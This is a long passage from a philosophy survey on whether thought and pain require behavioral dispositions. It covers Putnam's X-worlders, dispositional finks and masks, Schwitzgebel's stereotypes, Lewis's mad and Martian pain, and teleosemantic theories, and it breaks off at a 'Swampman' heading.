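A behaviorist is likely to object that nobody could ever distinguish X-worlders from people who really don't know what pain is, so the story is untestable and therefore meaningless or at least absurd. Putnam doubts that a consistent, grammatical story can hide an absurdity of this sort. He says that after thirty years of such claims, nobody had produced a convincing example, or a way of detecting the absurdity that didn't assume that untestable stories are nonsense. Even the favorite classroom example, that everything doubled in length last night, can have testable consequences. If the speed of light did not double as well, light would now seem to travel at half its former speed.

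For the sake of argument, though, Putnam accepts the demand for testability and tries to meet it. The story stipulates only that the X-worlders' overt *behavior* would not reveal their pain, so scientists could still examine their brains. Suppose that a characteristic electrical "spike" always accompanies pain in human beings, and that instruments show the same spike in X-worlders. Putnam concedes that this is too simple. The behaviorist can answer that the correlation holds for normal human beings, that X-worlders are plainly not normal in the relevant way, and that almost anything might cause a spike.

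Putnam then imagines better evidence. Scientists discover "V-waves" coming from human brains and find a fairly simple scheme for decoding them into English. They check the decoded English against what people are thinking, and it matches. When they apply the same scheme to the V-waves of X-worlders, they again get coherent English, including remarks about unbearable pain. Not just any cause could produce coherent English, and it would be silly to attribute it to chance. The only explanation that readily suggests itself is that these are the X-worlders' thoughts.

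The behaviorist may object that nobody has verified the decoding for X-worlders, since they will never confirm it. Putnam compares this to objecting that nobody has verified that there is cadmium in the sun. Scientists infer that there is from certain lines in the spectrum of sunlight, because heated cadmium produces those lines on Earth. Nobody has gone to the sun and heated cadmium there to check. Scientists accept the conclusion because it fits a large body of tested theory, and they don't have to rule out every strange alternative. X-worlders could be producing fake V-waves to amuse themselves. But if their brains otherwise look just like human brains, they would need a different way of producing the waves, and the behaviorist neither describes one nor has evidence for one.

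Putnam then considers a subtler objection. Perhaps he is treating as unquestionable the principle that anyone whose brain is in the same state as that of a human in pain is also in pain. If he would never give up this principle, he has made it true by definition and changed the meaning of "pain". The V-waves would then show only that X-worlders have "pain" in his new sense.

Putnam introduces "W-waves" to show that he would give up the principle. X-worlders' brains emit these waves but human brains do not, and the W-waves too decode into English. In them, the X-worlders gloat that the Earth people mistake the V-waves for their real thoughts and believe that the X-worlders are hiding their pains, when they have no pains to hide. Scientists would then doubt that the V-waves meant what they had seemed to mean. They might even decide that X-worlders think with something larger than their brains.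 Because such evidence could overturn the principle, the principle is not a definition. Putnam regards as true by definition only that an organism is in pain if it is in the same state as a human being in pain in all *relevant* respects. He adds a methodological rule that one should not suppose there are unknown relevant respects without a reason.

This is a good answer to the charge that the X-world is untestable. Carnap and Hempel accepted brain processes as evidence, so even their criterion of meaning gives no reason to call the story meaningless. V-waves are fictional, though researchers have begun to decode inner speech from real brain recordings. In the story, scientists must first test the decoder on people whose thoughts they can learn in another way, which in practice means people who talk. Those people's behavior is therefore part of the evidence for an X-worlder's pain, but this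 doesn't make the X-worlder's own behavior part of his pain.

### Hocutt's reply

Graham and other writers returned to the Spartans in the 1980s in the journal *Behaviorism*. In *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, Max Hocutt (1985) replies that critics have attacked a position few behaviorists held, namely that everyone in a given mental state is disposed to behave in one particular, obvious way. According to Hocutt, the usual behaviorist claim is weaker. It says that two people in different mental states must also differ in their dispositions to behave, in some way that an observer could *discover*. On this view, Spartans in pain don't have to moan, as long as they behave differently in some way from when they aren't in pain.

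Ordinary super-Spartans meet this condition because they say that they are in pain. X-worlders are a harder case. One with a burned hand might work a little more slowly or stay further from the stove. But Putnam could add that she makes an extra effort to work at her usual speed and stand where she usually does. She would then act just as she would without the pain, and would fail the condition if it concerns actual behavior.

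Her pain still affects what she *would* do. If somebody converted her, as in Putnam's story about the super-Spartan, she would wince if she were in pain and not otherwise. Her will might also give out. If differences like these count, the X-world does not refute Hocutt's version of behaviorism, and Putnam's conclusion is too strong. "Her pain changes how she is disposed to behave" is a behavioral statement of a sort, and the X-world does not show that it fails to follow from "she is in pain".

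But this version is much less informative about what pain is. A polio virus that causes no symptoms may still affect what would happen to the patient's body under other conditions. We would expect an inner cause to make such a difference, and nobody would conclude that polio consists in it. Specifying which differences matter in the X-worlder's case also requires mentioning a change in her beliefs or a failure of her will, which brings back the circle of belief and desire. Hocutt's condition is more plausible as a requirement for being in pain than as an account of what pain is.

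### People who are unable to act

The X-worlders have working voices and limbs but suppress their pain behavior. A person can suppress a scream only if she could otherwise scream. So even if Putnam's case shows that pain requires neither actual behavior nor a simple disposition to behave, it cannot show that a creature with no *capacity* for behavior could feel pain.

To a first approximation, Block defines a disposition as a set of conditionals of the form "if the thing receives input *i*, it emits output *o*." A capacity adds an internal state to the conditionals, so that if the thing is in state *s* and receives input *i*, it emits *o*. An intelligent person who has resolved to seem stupid keeps the capacity to give sensible answers, so perfect actors are not counterexamples to a behaviorism that requires only the capacity.

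Block thinks that paralysis is no problem for such a behaviorist either, as long as the conditionals include working output organs among the internal states they mention. By this standard, the woman who multiplies 17 by 19 has the capacity to say "323" because she would say it if her nerves worked. This is a loose use of "capacity", and applying the word to the built creature would be even looser.

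Paralysis is the easier case for a behaviorist who wants to define mental states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he can define wanting to move as being disposed to move *if able*, then specify the possible disabilities in physical terms, such as a severed spinal cord or curare poisoning. He can't do the same for X-worlders, because their reasons for not behaving are psychological. But paralysis is the harder case for the claim that a mind must be able to behave, because X-worlders are able to behave and the paralyzed woman, in the ordinary sense, is not.

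Putnam later went beyond people who hide their pain. *The Nature of Mental States* describes two animals whose motor nerves have all been cut. Their actual and potential behavior is the same because both have virtually none. But one has also had its pain fibers cut, so only the other feels pain. If that is right, pain can't be a behavioral disposition and doesn't require one.

The example depends on what one means by potential behavior. Putnam limits it to bodily movements in response to stimuli at the body's surface, and he excludes what the animals would do if somebody operated on their brains. A defender of the looser notion of capacity will want to include something similar, such as the fact that if a surgeon rejoined the motor nerves, the animal that feels pain would cry out and the other would not. Both sides can agree about what goes on in the animals but disagree about whether what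 an animal would do after surgery gives it a behavioral property now. It seems strange to say that the suffering animal can already cry out.

### From pain to thought

These examples are all about pain, so a follower of Place could accept them and still hold that belief and understanding are dispositions to behave. The X-worlder does have a thought about disgracing his family that he never expresses. But Putnam presents this thought as accompanying the pain, and doesn't argue separately that thoughts can go unexpressed.

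Putnam's case can be adapted from pain to thinking. Suppose an X-worlder whose code forbids arithmetic works out in her head that 17 times 19 is 323, then pretends not to know what multiplication is. This seems as coherent as the original. Block, who uses "intelligent" to mean something like having thought or reason, gives a similar example of an intelligent machine that never acts intelligently because it is programmed to believe that doing so is against its interests. He concludes that no behavioral disposition is necessary for intelligence.

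In these cases, most of the thinker's mental life still shows in her behavior. The secret arithmetician talks to her neighbors, votes and cooks dinner. Any one of her thoughts can stay hidden, but it doesn't follow that all of them can, just as any member of a chess club could lose every game she plays against the others but not every member could. A behaviorist might say that her secret sum counts as a thought because it belongs to a mind that shows itself in other ways. A behaviorist could say the same about the pain of Putnam's original X-worlders, since they share a language and run a society.

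Nor can one simply combine the case of the secret arithmetician with that of the severed nerves to show that thinking requires no capacity for behavior. If she were willing, the secret arithmetician could do everything that Ryle would look for in someone who understands multiplication, such as correcting a mistake, explaining a step or working out the price of 17 tickets. Her silence therefore doesn't refute the view that understanding consists in such abilities. Cutting her motor nerves would take away her power to use them, but someone who holds that view may deny that what then passes through her mind is still multiplication. The animal with intact pain fibers doesn't settle this, because feeling pain does not seem to require knowing how to do anything.

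## Dispositions that are blocked or never triggered

Cutting the secret arithmetician's motor nerves seems to take away her power to answer questions about multiplication. A dispositionalist can reply that she still has the power and that the operation only stops her from exercising it, as packing stops a fragile glass from breaking. On this view a thinker needs dispositions to behave, but those dispositions may never produce any behavior.

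Almost everyone accepts that a disposition can go unobserved because its stimulus never occurs. Cases where the stimulus occurs but something blocks the response are harder. For example, a paralyzed woman might hear a question, know the answer, and want to give it, but be unable to respond. Whether she is disposed to answer depends on what it takes to have a disposition, which philosophers have mostly discussed using examples involving glasses and wires.

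### Finks and masks

According to the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if it would give *r* if it underwent *s*. The woman fails this test, so a dispositionalist who holds that her injury has blocked her disposition to answer, rather than removed it, must reject the analysis.

In C. B. Martin's counterexample, a wire is "live" if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Martin's "electro-fink" as a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live. The dead wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so the simple analysis wrongly implies that it is already live. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor approaches. That wire is live as long as no conductor comes near it,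 yet it would not conduct if touched.

David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, considers an objection about timing. If the device works instantly, it involves a strange sort of causation, and our judgments about such a fantastic case may not be worth much. If it takes a moment, the wire conducts during that moment, so the conditional is true after all. Lewis answers that some dispositions take time to manifest, such as the wire's disposition to carry enough current, for long enough, to electrocute someone. An ordinary circuit breaker, if it were sensitive and fast enough, could prevent this by cutting the current partway through.

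Lewis argues that a thing can be fragile even if it would turn tough as soon as anyone struck it. He imagines a sorcerer who is fond of one fragile glass. The sorcerer does nothing to the glass, but he has resolved that if anyone strikes it, he will cast a spell that makes it tough before it can break. So it would not break if struck. But it is exactly like the other glasses from the same production line, and they are fragile. Lewis holds that two things with the same intrinsic properties, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. The sorcerer's glass is therefore fragile too, and a disposition of the sorcerer protects it.

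Packing protects a glass differently, by interrupting the process that leads from the blow to the break while leaving the glass's structure unchanged. Mark Johnston says the packing *masks* the glass's disposition to break. Alexander Bird calls such a thing an *antidote*, and real antidotes can work this way. If someone swallows arsenic and its antidote, the arsenic in his stomach may still be poisonous, although it does not kill him.

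If the woman's injury blocks a disposition that she still has, it is a mask. It was there before anyone asked her anything, and the question does not make her forget the answer. (A fink would be more like an examiner's question that throws a student into a panic and wipes the answer from her memory.)

Some philosophers reject all these counterexamples. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen say that a glass in packing is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, rather than simply when struck. The simple analysis gives the same result. They could also say that the woman is disposed to answer when someone asks her *and her nerves work*. She would then have a disposition connected with answering even if there are no masks, and the dispute would be over whether this is the disposition that thinking requires.

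### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis keeps a conditional but adds a causal basis, the property that joins with the stimulus to cause the response. His analysis, slightly reworded, is this:

*A thing x is disposed at time t to respond to stimulus s with r if and only if x has at t some intrinsic property B such that, for some later time t′, if x underwent s at t and kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of x's responding with r.*

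The condition that *x* keeps *B* solves the problem of finks. The sorcerer's glass has a certain molecular structure, and if someone struck the glass and it kept that structure for long enough, it would break. The sorcerer would not let it keep the structure, but we can still ask what would happen if it did. The dead wire with the electro-fink attached counts as dead because it does not yet have a suitable *B*.

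Lewis requires *B* to be an intrinsic property of the thing that has the disposition because of cases like Willie's. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but anyone who bothers him will regret it, because his very big brother is neither weak nor a pacifist. Lewis attributes the disposition that makes Willie dangerous to bother to the brother rather than to Willie, because its basis is an intrinsic property of the brother.

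An *x-complete* cause includes every intrinsic property of *x* that helps to bring about the response, though it may leave out things outside *x*. Without this condition, a glass that had half of what it takes to be fragile, and would acquire the other half if struck, would count as fragile now.

Masks are still a problem for Lewis's analysis. A glass in packing keeps its structure throughout and doesn't break, so the analysis implies that it is not disposed to break when struck. Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, imagines that if someone struck the glass, the sorcerer would cover it in a protective coating instead of changing the glass itself. Lewis's analysis then implies that the glass is not fragile. It is odd for the glass's fragility to depend on how the sorcerer would protect it, since the glass is exactly the same in both stories until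 someone strikes it.

In a brief discussion of masks, Lewis says he thinks we should define a poison as a substance disposed to kill if someone swallows it *without its antidote*. Others may prefer the shorter definition and say that antidotes mask the disposition to kill. He suspects that these are only two ways of describing the same facts. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, his answer is in tension with what he says about the sorcerer. If the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing, it differs in its dispositions from an unpacked glass that is intrinsically just like it. In his argument about the sorcerer's glass, Lewis assumed that this could not happen.

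To repair the conditional analysis, Schlosser first asks what would happen if the stimulus could affect the causal basis only through the process that produces the response. For finks, this gives the same results as Lewis's analysis, and Schlosser then extends the idea to masks. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman replace the single conditional with the claim that a thing is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the specific situations in which C holds. On this view, a packed glass is fragile because it would break in enough of the situations in which something strikes it, including many in which it is not packed.

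What this proposal implies about the paralyzed woman depends on which situations we include. She never answers if her injury stays the same in all of them, but she may answer in most if it can vary. It is natural to include situations where the glass has no packing, because the packing is not part of the glass. The injury is part of the woman, so the same reason does not support including situations where she is uninjured.

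### Masks inside the thing

An X-worlder's resolve to hide her pain is part of her, just as an injury is part of the person who has it. If a mask must lie outside the thing whose disposition it blocks, neither the resolve nor the injury is a mask.

Choi thinks that a thing's own intrinsic properties cannot fink or mask its dispositions. He imagines an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass and another intrinsic property that would destroy this microstructure if anyone struck the object. He denies that this object is fragile. He thinks shape is different, because something can be triangular even if its own nature would make it rectangular as soon as anyone began counting its corners. Toby Handfield takes Choi's central idea to be that this is how dispositions differ from properties such as shape. Lewis, by contrast, allowed that one thing could be disposed both to break when struck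 and not to break when struck, as long as one of these dispositions was finkish.

Choi has several critics, including Lauren Ashwell and Randolph Clarke. In *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (2015), Simon Kittle discusses two of Clarke's examples. In one, a strong man acquires an intrinsic property that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. Clarke thinks the man is still strong until he touches one. The other is from a game of American football Clarke played when he was eight or nine. He broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. He was able to carry it to the goal, but his own tendency to drop the ball while running stopped him.

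Choi objects that this kind of reasoning attributes too many dispositions. Aluminum has the sort of microstructure that disposes metals to rust, but a protective layer of oxide on its surface keeps it from rusting away. A healthy bird is heavy enough to fall, but it flies. If the strong man is still strong, we could equally say that aluminum is disposed to rust and every healthy bird is disposed to drop to the ground, and that something inside them masks the disposition.

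Kittle suggests using two features of dispositions to tell the cases apart. First, circumstances help to define a disposition. He imagines Ally, a metallurgist who sorts metal rods by whether they break when dropped at 10 to 20 kelvin. At home she might sort the same rods differently without contradicting herself, because a rod can be disposed to break in extreme cold but not at room temperature. Second, dispositions differ in strength. An irascible man may lose his temper only half the times that someone provokes him.

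Kittle proposes that a thing cannot have two opposed dispositions if both are very reliable and the same circumstances define them (or one set includes the other). The bird reliably flies in ordinary air, so it is not disposed to fall there, though it may be disposed to fall in a vacuum. The young Clarke could be disposed both to score and to drop the ball, because neither disposition was very reliable.

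By this test, an X-worlder who never slips is not reliably disposed to scream in everyday life, though she may be disposed to scream in circumstances where she no longer cares about the code. Similarly, whether or not we call the paralyzed woman's injury a mask, she is not disposed to answer in her present condition but is disposed to answer in circumstances where her nerves work. This stretches Kittle's idea, since his circumstances are things like temperature and altitude, not the state of the thing's own parts. It also brings him close to Choi and Gundersen.

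### Asking a paralyzed patient whether Paris is in France

A visitor asks the woman whether Paris is in France. She hears the question, understands it and wants to say "yes". Suppose her injury is in the brainstem, which carries movement signals from the cortex toward the muscles. Is she disposed to say "yes"?

On the simple analysis, she lacks the disposition, because she would not say "yes". The same is true on Lewis's analysis. The obvious candidate for *B* is the state of her brain that stores her knowledge of Paris, together with whatever else in her brain still works. She would keep all of this after hearing the question, but it would not cause her to say "yes". Adding more of her present intrinsic properties to *B* does not help, because she has lost the working connection to her muscles, and the analysis only lets us suppose that she keeps properties she already has.

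Attributing the disposition to her brain instead does not satisfy a behavioral requirement, because the brain's response would be a motor command, which is brain activity and not behavior. The injured brainstem is part of the brain, so the injury is external only if we consider just the undamaged cortex. The cortex cannot say anything, but it could be disposed to send out the motor commands for "yes" when signals from her ears bring it the question. Assuming that this part of her brain still works normally, both analyses agree that it has this disposition.

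We could say instead that the cortex is disposed to make a body say "yes". Lewis discusses a similar case of paired dispositions, in which a yellow disc is disposed to cause a certain sensation in him and he is disposed to have that sensation in response to the disc. Saul Kripke imagined a shade called "killer yellow" that would instantly kill anyone who saw it. Lewis thinks a disc of this color might still be disposed to look yellow, because its disposition is to affect viewers who still have their own disposition to respond. The cortex might likewise still be disposed to move a body that responds as the woman's once did. This is reasonable, much as a key is still the right shape for a lock that someone has melted down.

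It does not follow that the *woman* is disposed to speak. An engine may be disposed to turn an axle, but if someone has removed the axle and wheels, the car is not disposed to move when the driver presses the pedal. A dispositionalist could require only that a thinker have some *part* with the right disposition. The woman would meet this requirement, and the built creature might too, if its inner workings could control a body attached to them.

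### Schwitzgebel's dispositions to think and feel

Schwitzgebel's account of belief includes more than dispositions to behave, so he does not need to settle any of this. Each belief, he says, has a *dispositional stereotype*, the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with it. The stereotype for the belief that there is beer in the fridge includes behavioral dispositions, such as being ready to offer a thirsty guest a beer. It also includes phenomenal dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise if the beer has gone, and cognitive dispositions to enter other mental states that experience does not wholly capture, for example by concluding that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief, because believing something only requires matching its stereotype closely enough, and how close that is varies with the context.

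These dispositions hold only other things being equal. Joe, who is stingy with his beer, may not offer any or even admit that he has it. He still believes it is there, and his stinginess excuses his silence. A language barrier with his guest would also excuse it, as would a bomb set to go off if he spoke. Schwitzgebel holds that an excused departure from the stereotype doesn't count against the belief at all, and he names physical incapacity as one of the clearest excuses.

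So the woman believes that Paris is in France. When the visitor asks, she thinks "yes, of course". She would be surprised by a map that put Paris in Belgium, and if she heard that a friend was going to Paris, she would conclude that he was going to France. Her injury excuses her silence. Schwitzgebel makes the same reply about Putnam's super-Spartans, who are excused because they have a reason to hide their pain, and about Strawson's Weather Watchers, who are excused because they cannot act. He adds that they all have the phenomenal and cognitive dispositions that go with believing. Otherwise, he says, "there really would be no reason to regard them as believing".

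This last remark matters more than the excuses. A teapot is also physically incapable of saying that Paris is in France, and nobody thinks this excuses it. The woman, unlike the teapot, has the inner dispositions, and these seem to be enough for belief without any behavioral ones. So although Schwitzgebel takes believing to consist in having dispositions, his theory does not appear to require a capacity for behavior. It also relies on occurrent thoughts, such as the woman's silent "yes, of course", to show that a person has the belief, but it doesn't explain what those thoughts are.

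Claims that hold "other things being equal" can also be too easy to defend. Several philosophers have worried that "it would break if struck, other things being equal" means only that it would break unless it didn't. Schwitzgebel admits that he has no rule for distinguishing excused departures from unexcused ones. He says we have to judge, among other things, how widely a departure is likely to spread. If Joe's guest started speaking his language, Joe would behave like anyone else who believes there is beer in the fridge. No change we can expect in the woman's circumstances would make her speak. But her departure from the stereotype is limited in another way, because it affects only her movements, not her experiences or inferences.

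Moore and Botterill doubt that most beliefs have stereotypes at all. The belief about beer seems to have one because many people like beer and have similar customs about guests. How someone acts on coming to believe that it is 6:30 in the morning depends on whether she has a train to catch and whether she is in bed or on a battlefield. The belief that Napoleon died on St. Helena has little regular connection with anything most people want. Perhaps people who have this belief are disposed to say so when asked, if they want to be informative. Moore and Botterill call this a "quiz-game version of dispositionalism". The belief that Paris is in France is much the same for anyone not planning a trip, so a purely behavioral stereotype for it would consist almost entirely of saying so when asked, which the woman can't do.

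Schwitzgebel can point to her inner dispositions, such as her surprise at the map. Moore and Botterill think these too are effects of the belief, not what it consists in. They ask what the belief could be in someone who departs from the stereotype. An albino tiger is a tiger because it has the same underlying nature as a striped one, but if believing is only matching a stereotype, belief has no such underlying nature.

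Joe, when he has blacked out, is a better case for this objection than the paralyzed woman, since she matches so much of the stereotype. Schwitzgebel also treats blacking out as an excuse. If Joe still believes there is beer in his fridge and his neighbor, who has also blacked out, does not, the difference between them is presumably something in their brains. A dispositionalist can call it the basis of Joe's dispositions. Moore and Botterill would say it is the belief itself, a piece of stored information that does not incline Joe to do or feel anything in particular until it combines with his other mental states.

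Schwitzgebel's main reason for preferring dispositions is that people sometimes match a stereotype only in part. Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but she becomes suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she "really" believes. Moore and Botterill reply with Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum's distinction between failing to store information and failing to access it. A man who cannot recall an old friend's name but can pick it out from a list has stored the name and has trouble accessing it. Someone else may have stored two beliefs that conflict. Both match a stereotype only in part, but for different reasons, which a list of their dispositions does not explain.

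Card sorting raises a similar problem. People asked to pick out the spades and clubs from a pack are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although the correct cards are the same. A representationalist, who takes beliefs to involve stored representations, can say that the second group's belief about the task contains negations, which take extra work to apply. A dispositionalist can say that the two groups have different dispositions but still needs to explain why. The dispositionalist may accept the representationalist's explanation for human beings and add that a creature with quite different inner workings would have the same beliefs if it had the same dispositions. That seems a fair answer, though it still relies on representations for most of the explanation.

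If the representationalists are right, the woman's belief about Paris is intact and she has lost only one of the ways it used to affect the world. They don't need to find a masked disposition to speak. Behavior still has some place in Moore and Botterill's account, however, because they say a stored representation is a belief if it has the right sort of influence on behavior, thinking and experience.

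### The dilemma about prostheses

A philosopher who thinks that thinking requires a behavioral disposition, but that something may block the disposition, has to say what would count as unblocking it. A device might, for example, read signals from the woman's cortex and speak for her. If the mere possibility of such a device means that she is disposed to answer now, the requirement may exclude almost nothing, because engineers could attach some device to almost anything. If no possible prosthesis or repair counts, she has no disposition to behave in any way, but she is still thinking, so thinking does not require such a disposition.

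It is hard to believe that she does not think, though saying so would avoid the second conclusion. Suppose that surgeons fit the device one morning, and she uses it to say that she worked out 17 times 19 during the night and got 323. Someone who denies that she was thinking must either reject her report or say that the morning's surgery made it true that she had been thinking the night before.

A more promising reply is that some prostheses count and others don't. If someone fixes a talking machine to a stone and the machine says "yes" when a visitor asks about Paris, the stone has not acquired a disposition to answer questions. It is in the same position as Willie, whose brother does the fighting. By contrast, the woman's device would say "yes" about France and "no" about Belgium because of what is in her cortex. So a dispositionalist can count devices that transmit a thinker's answers and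 exclude those that supply the answers themselves. A device that guessed the rest of her sentence from the first word would do some of both, but the distinction can be useful despite such borderline cases.

The device's unusual route from brain to speech need not matter. Lewis observes that fragile things have to break by a fairly direct and standard process. If a man who hates styrofoam tears up a styrofoam dish whenever he hears something strike it, that does not make the dish fragile. But HIV is a lethal virus even though it kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defenses against other infections. Answering a question seems more like being lethal, in that the process need not be direct or standard. People already answer by speaking, writing or nodding, and if the device reported what the woman meant to say, it would be natural to say that she had answered.

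With this restriction the requirement is not empty, since stones fail it, but it now excludes little that anyone would have taken for a thinker. The built creature meets it if a device could pick up its count of the birds and announce it. A thinker now needs only inner states that could guide behavior if someone connected them to an output. Perhaps every thinker has such states. A philosopher who holds that thinking requires nothing behavioral could agree, because this is a claim about what goes on inside a thinker.

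Another possible reply is that "can" depends on the circumstances the speaker has in mind. A nurse who says that the woman can't answer need not be disagreeing with a surgeon who says that she can, given the right implant, any more than Ally contradicts herself about the rods. But whether the woman is thinking about Paris doesn't depend on what either of them has in mind, so a requirement on thinking has to specify the relevant circumstances. She fails the requirement if those circumstances include her injury, but if they include any implant that would transmit her answers, the built creature passes too.

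Perhaps the relevant difference is between restoring a power and adding one. Rejoining the woman's nerves would restore her voice, whereas an engineer who gave the built creature a voice would be adding one, so it is natural to call only the first "unblocking". But this difference need not lie in a thinker's present dispositions. Suppose someone assembled an exact duplicate of the woman last night, injury included. The duplicate has never spoken, so repairing her nerves would give her a voice for the first time. If Lewis is right that things with the same intrinsic properties have the same dispositions under the same laws, the two women have the same dispositions. Anyone who thinks that the injury blocks the original woman's speech, but that the duplicate has no speech to block, must appeal to something else, such as the original's past or her species.

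## Ties to behavior through a species, a history or an inner role

The duplicate of the paralyzed woman, assembled overnight, has the same brain and the same injury but a different past, and perhaps no species. A philosopher who wants to keep some tie between thought and behavior could look for it in a thinker's history or species, whether or not that thinker can speak or move. Another option is to look at how the thinker's thoughts affect one another.

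### The madman and the Martian

Lewis's 1980 paper *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* describes two imaginary sufferers. The madman is a human whose brain is in the same state as other people's when they are in pain. But this state turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. The Martian reacts to pain much as we do, but his pain occurs when cavities in his feet inflate. Lewis wanted a theory on which both are in pain. A functionalist who requires the state to play the pain role in the sufferer himself must exclude the madman, and an identity theorist who equates pain with a human neural state must exclude the Martian.

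Alward (2004) sets out Lewis's solution in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*. A state is pain *for a population* if and only if, with few exceptions, it has the usual causes and effects of pain in members of that population. An individual is in pain if and only if he is in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. If that state is the firing of certain nerve fibers in humans, the madman is in pain when his fibers fire, regardless of how he behaves as a result.

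Paralysis is an easy case for this account. Suppose that when most people multiply 17 by 19, their brains go through a pattern of activity that makes them ready to say "323". The woman's brain goes through the same pattern. It can't lead to speech in her, but it does in human beings generally, so she is doing the multiplication. *Reduction of Mind* (Lewis 1994) allows that someone with total and incurable paralysis could have a rich mental life and no behavioral dispositions at all, so Lewis doesn't need to find a masked disposition in the woman.

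Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, extends the account from pain to belief and desire. He gives the example of a mass-produced calculator model in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. One calculator has a factory defect that gives the state a different role. Lewis holds that when this calculator is in the state, it still has that number in register 17, because that is what the state does in the model generally. Similarly, a man might believe himself a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in other people, even if nobody who studied him in isolation would interpret the state that way.

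A less generous theory than this can still count the woman as thinking, because her thought lacks only its usual effects on speech and movement. She can still check her answer, remember it and be surprised if someone says it is 322. But suppose a man's brain goes through the same pattern whenever he smells cheese, and the pattern only causes him to hum. By the standard of the calculator, he seems to multiply 17 by 19 each time. This is harder to believe than mad pain, because a calculation seems to need some connection with an earlier step or a later conclusion.

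Behavior still matters on Lewis's account, because exceptions cannot be common. He thinks that stories in which mental states depart further from their usual roles eventually stop making sense, because names like "belief" no longer apply to those states. To that extent, he says, analytic behaviorism was right. He quotes D. M. Armstrong's remark that any true theory of mind has "a debt to pay, and a peace to be made, with behaviourism".

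### Thinkers without a population

Lewis gives four considerations for choosing the appropriate population. It should be the human population, since "pain" is our word; the individual should belong to it; he should not be exceptional in it; and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. When these conflict, we have to weigh them. The appropriate population for the Martian is other Martians, although they aren't human, and for the madman it is human beings, although he is exceptional among them.

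Alward argues that no weighting of Lewis's criteria gives the right results. Robots of one design are not a natural kind, so comparing a robot with similar robots rather than with human beings requires giving more weight to its being typical than to the population's being human. But the madman might be typical of some larger natural group that includes humanity, and comparing him with human beings rather than with that group requires the opposite weighting. Lewis concedes that his criteria cannot settle every hard case, and says that where they conflict, a person's attitudes may be indeterminate. *Is Lewis's Mixed Theory Mixed Up?* (2012) counts this in the theory's favor, on the grounds that it is sometimes plausibly indeterminate whether something is in pain.

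The built creature, which has sense organs but no means of output, has no others of its kind. Lewis says that if a being were unique, it would be right to interpret it in isolation. Its states would then have to play their roles in the creature itself, where they never produce behavior, so appealing to a population doesn't help. Lewis also counts ways that members of a kind might have been, and these could include versions of the creature with a voice. But then we would need to know which additions are allowed, the same difficulty that arose with prostheses.

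If the engineer later builds ten thousand more of these creatures, all with voices, the original will resemble the defective calculator. Its inner states may then take on the meaning they have in the others. It seems wrong that what somebody built on Friday could affect whether the original was counting birds on Tuesday.

Schwitzgebel (2011), in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*, makes a similar objection. He imagines a man in a state that plays the role of pain in most people but the role of hunger in him and perhaps a few others. On Lewis's account the man is in pain. If he killed everyone who was not like him, he would no longer be exceptional, and his pain would turn into hunger. Lewis has to accept that the man's feeling would change along with the label, because Lewis's original paper ends by insisting that for a state to be pain is for it to feel painful. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript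 to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, stands by that claim. An epidemic that paralyzed nearly everyone could threaten the woman's thoughts in much the same way.

A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post suggested that the appropriate population could be extinct. If a car company builds one prototype without seatbelts and then goes bankrupt, the prototype is still an unusual example of its model. On this view, the massacre would not relieve pain. Schwitzgebel replied that what a person feels would then depend on distant events that may have left no trace in his brain. Lewis presents his view as a compromise. He accepts that a person's mental states are intrinsic to him, but holds that what makes them the mental states they are depends to a limited extent on others of his kind.

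### What a state was selected to do

Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and David Papineau, in *Reality and Representation* (1987), make history part of the theory from the start. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and their doing so helps explain why hearts still exist. A heart too diseased to pump still has this function. Millikan points out that most sperm never fertilize an egg, although that is what they are for.

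Theories of this kind explain what a mental state is about by what the state, or the mechanism that produces it, was selected or learned to do. In one of Millikan's examples, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers take cover. The slap means danger, even when it is a false alarm, because taking cover has helped beavers only when there was danger. Millikan treats signals inside an animal similarly, with one part producing them and another using them. Papineau ties content to action more directly. Roughly, a desire is for the result it has the function of bringing about, and a belief's content is the condition under which acting on it would satisfy the thinker's desires.

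On these theories, the woman's mental states can keep their content after her injury, just as a diseased heart keeps its function. Even someone paralyzed from before birth inherits brain mechanisms with a long history of guiding behavior. The theory also allows for thoughts that natural selection did not specifically favor, such as the thought that 17 times 19 is 323. A honeybee's dance can direct other bees to a place that no bee has danced about before, because selection favored a general system for matching dances to places. Millikan could say that evolution and learning have similarly given people general capacities for forming new thoughts.

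The connection with behavior may also be looser than it seems. For example, selection can favor an inner state because it helps keep an animal's temperature steady, which need not involve behavior. Most of the relevant history is a history of behavior, but that seems to be a fact about the animals we know, not a consequence of the theory. Millikan also allows artifacts to get functions from their makers' intentions. If she is right, the built creature could be counting birds because its engineer designed its states to keep count. A physically identical creature that came together by accident could not be counting them, at least at first.

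### Swampman

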